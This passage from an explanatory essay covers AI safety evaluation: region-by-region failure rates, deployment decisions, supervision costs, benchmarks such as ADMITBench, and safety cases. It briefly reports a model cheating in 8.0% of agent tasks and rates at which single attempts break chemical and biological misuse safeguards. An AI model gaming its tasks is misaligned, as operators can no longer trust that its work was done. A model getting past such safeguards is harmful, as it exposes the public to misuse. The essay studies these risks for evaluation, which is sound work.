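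Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results by hazard. Its November report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse. As an agent, the model cheated in 8.0% of ordinary tasks. A company that wants an agent to write code would probably look at the cheating rate first, while a public health official would probably start with the biological misuse rate.

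### When regions change the decision

A region report changes a release decision only if someone can limit deployment by region. Suppose each successful or unsuccessful use of a system is worth 1, and each failure also costs 500. If region $i$ has a share $w_i$ of use and a failure rate $p_i$, the average value of a use is

$$V = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - 500\,p_i)$$

An operator who must deploy everywhere or nowhere needs to know only the sign of $V$, while one who can choose regions keeps only those whose term in $V$ is positive.

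In an invented example, a warehouse robot makes 70% of its trips in aisles without people, where 0.05% of trips fail, and 30% in aisles with people, where 0.6% fail. Each trip earns the company 1 unit, and each failure loses it 500. Per 1,000 trips, the empty aisles contribute $700 \times 0.75 = 525$ and the others $300 \times (-2) = -600$. The total is −75, so a company with only a single verdict for the whole warehouse would not deploy the robot. If it could fence off the empty aisles and run the robot only there, it would gain 525. If only 0.1% of trips failed near people, the robot would be worth running in both kinds of aisle, and the breakdown would not change the company's decision.

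When deployment is all or nothing, a buyer can still put their own shares of use into the formula, but they have to make a single yes/no decision.

Nobody can enforce limits on how a model is used once its weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can remove its filters, train it further and connect it to any tools. In the 2024 safety grades from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two models from the French company Mistral, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, earned a "Good" with a filter on their outputs and a "Fair" without it. Ghosh and colleagues advise people who run open models to use the provider's entire system, including its filters, but someone with bad intentions has no reason to follow this advice.

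A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to judge the model without its safeguards, across every use people might make of it. A single verdict fits that decision better than a map, especially because the developer can't take the weights back. The map is still useful to people who download the model, since a company can restrict its own copy to the regions labeled "safe".

Models that customers reach only through the developer's servers fall between the robot and the public weights. The developer can limit their use by account, tool or topic, but these limits work only as well as the developer can check who the user is and what they are asking for.

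### Deciding about an unknown region

With the same values, a system is worth using in a region if its failure rate there is below the break-even rate of 1/500, or 0.2%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 1,497 tests without a failure, according to the failure-free formula. If the loss from a failure were a million instead of 500, it would take about three million tests.

An operator who lacks this evidence can exclude the region, test it, or allow the system there under supervision. The best choice depends on how often cases in the region will come up. Suppose the operator thinks failure rates of 0.02% and 2% are equally likely. Each test costs 1, and failures during testing do no harm. A supervisor costs 0.3 per use and stops 90% of failures before they cause damage.

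| Option | Value per use if 0.02% fail | Value per use if 2% fail | Expected total, 1,000 uses | Expected total, 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow without checks | 0.90 | −9.00 | −4,050 | −40,500 |
| Allow under supervision | 0.69 | −0.30 | 195 | 1,950 |
| Test, then allow if it passes | 0.67 | 0 | −340 | 2,660 |

The last row's values per use leave out the cost of testing, which the totals include. The operator can stop at the first failure, so the test takes about 670 runs on average. The value is 0.67 instead of 0.90 because even a system with a failure rate of 0.02% has a 26% chance of failing the test.

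Supervision is the best option here for a rare region. Testing is better if the system will be used there more than about 4,900 times before the certificate expires. Supervised use can also supply the missing evidence if the operator records every failure, including those the supervisor stopped.

All of this depends on how many failures the supervisor catches. If it catches 90%, supervised use breaks even at a failure rate of 1.4%, and 213 clean tests are enough to certify that rate. If it catches 50%, the break-even rate is 0.28%. If it caught only 16%, as GPT-4 did when checking block plans, the break-even rate would be 0.17%, lower than with no supervisor.

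An operator can also let the system advise but not act. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. It distinguishes three levels of authority: giving advice only, proposing limited actions for a person to approve, and acting alone within fixed limits. Poor sensor data can lower a model's authority during an incident, but the model can't raise it by arguing that a stronger action is necessary. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid answers, so a model can pass by handing over a case it can't judge. So far the test has profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues stress that passing it does not show that a model or a plant is safe.

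### Moving only through known space

Robot planners have a precise version of the rule that unknown does not mean safe. *SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for drones in unmapped buildings. The planner divides the space into small cubes and marks each as free, occupied or unknown. The drone may fly to a cube only if the whole box of space needed there for its body and safety margin is known to be free.

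This rule could leave a drone stuck. If its camera points forwards, it never sees the space above it, so it can't climb through a hole in the ceiling. The planner gets around this by keeping two maps:

1. On an optimistic map, where unknown space counts as passable, it finds a route to the goal.
2. It follows the route to the first point where the drone's box is not known to be free.
3. It looks for a position from which the camera can see the missing space.
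4. If the drone can reach this position through known free space, it flies there and looks. If not, the position becomes a goal of its own, and the planner starts again from step 1.

In 100 randomized tasks across five environments, the drone reached every goal and almost never entered space it had not checked. Yuan and colleagues also prove that an exhaustive version of the search always reaches the goal if suitable viewpoints exist and the sensors are perfect. A camera that registers a glass door as open space would not meet the second condition.

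An evaluator with a limited budget can use the same idea to decide what to test next. They can test the unknown region that prevents the system's most valuable use, rather than spreading tests evenly over all unknown regions. The system is kept out of that region until the result is in.

### How regions can mislead

An evaluator can make a system look safer than it is by drawing boundaries around the failures after seeing the results. Suppose a system fails in 1.2% of cases, scattered over the whole space. In 1,000 tests the evaluator sees 12 failures and draws a small "unsafe" region around each. If these regions contain 20 tests in total, the other 980 tests have no failures, which seems to show a failure rate below about 0.3%. But in 980 new tests from the same area, about 12 would fail. A reader can check for this by asking whether the evaluator set the boundaries before running the tests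 behind each label. Standard regions also help. For example, a vendor that takes the AILuminate test can't redraw the hazard categories and doesn't know the private prompts.

Reporting the classified share by volume instead of use can make a map look nearly complete. If a developer certifies a chatbot in 19 of 20 languages, but 40% of requests are in the remaining language, the classified share is 95% by number of languages and 60% by use. A buyer can check this by counting how many of their own last 1,000 requests fall under each label.

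Readers can also easily mistake "unknown" for "safe", especially when a developer lists the known dangers and doesn't mention the rest. Suppose 70% of use has a "safe" label, 5% has an "unsafe" label and 25% has none. Then between 5% and 30% of use may be in unsafe regions, and an honest summary gives both numbers. The system's default behavior in unlabeled regions also matters. If it carries on as usual, the operator is treating those regions as safe even though the report hasn't labeled them safe.

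Anyone who condenses the regions into one grade needs a rule to keep an average from hiding failures. In Misra and colleagues' test, a proposed action has to pass five groups of checks, including whether the evidence is valid and whether the model has the authority to act. If it fails any of them, it gets no overall score, so good results elsewhere can't make up for the failure. An evaluator could likewise withhold the overall grade from any system with an unsafe region that the operator can't close off.

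### Safety cases: a verdict with its conditions attached

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and car industries have long combined a verdict with its limits in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe in a given context". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

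A safety case for the warehouse robot might start from the claim that this version is acceptably safe in the fenced aisles until the end of June. Four narrower claims would support it:

- In the fenced aisles, the failure rate is below 0.2%, as 1,497 clean tests show at 95% confidence.
- People can't enter without opening a gate, and an opened gate stops the robot before they reach it.
- The robot stays out of every region that is unsafe or unknown.
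- The company retests the robot after any change to its software or to the layout.

The region report supplies much of the evidence, and the safety case adds the reasoning that connects it to the decision. A manager who needs a yes or no can read the safety case's main claim. A safety engineer can check the claims that support it and, if one fails, knows that the main claim is no longer supported.

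Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but criticize how AI researchers have used them. Most published sketches concern the moment of deployment, and their argument is that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step. They also found a sketch in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

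Other critics doubt the whole safety-case approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing case. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety," in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

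Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to poor safety cases. In established practice, a team starts the case at the beginning of development, collects evidence about risks throughout, and keeps revising the case until the system goes out of service. This is a good answer to Bowen and colleagues, because having to keep the case up to date gives the developer a reason to continue testing. It is less convincing against Greenblatt, because the developer writing the case still wants to release the model, however early it starts. An outside reviewer who chooses some of the regions and runs some of the tests would address that problem more directly.

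The comparison with aviation also has limits. Aircraft engineers can often calculate how a design choice affects the risk of a particular failure, but developers of language models can seldom do this for a choice of training data. Their safety cases will probably continue to depend heavily on tests of the finished model, and therefore on how well those tests represent the way the model is used.

The phrase "in a given context" is also a problem for models with public weights, because the developer can't enforce any of the conditions and the context becomes whatever anyone does with the model. The safety case then can't rely on restrictions on use, so for the most serious harms the developer has to argue that the model is unable to cause them (an inability argument).
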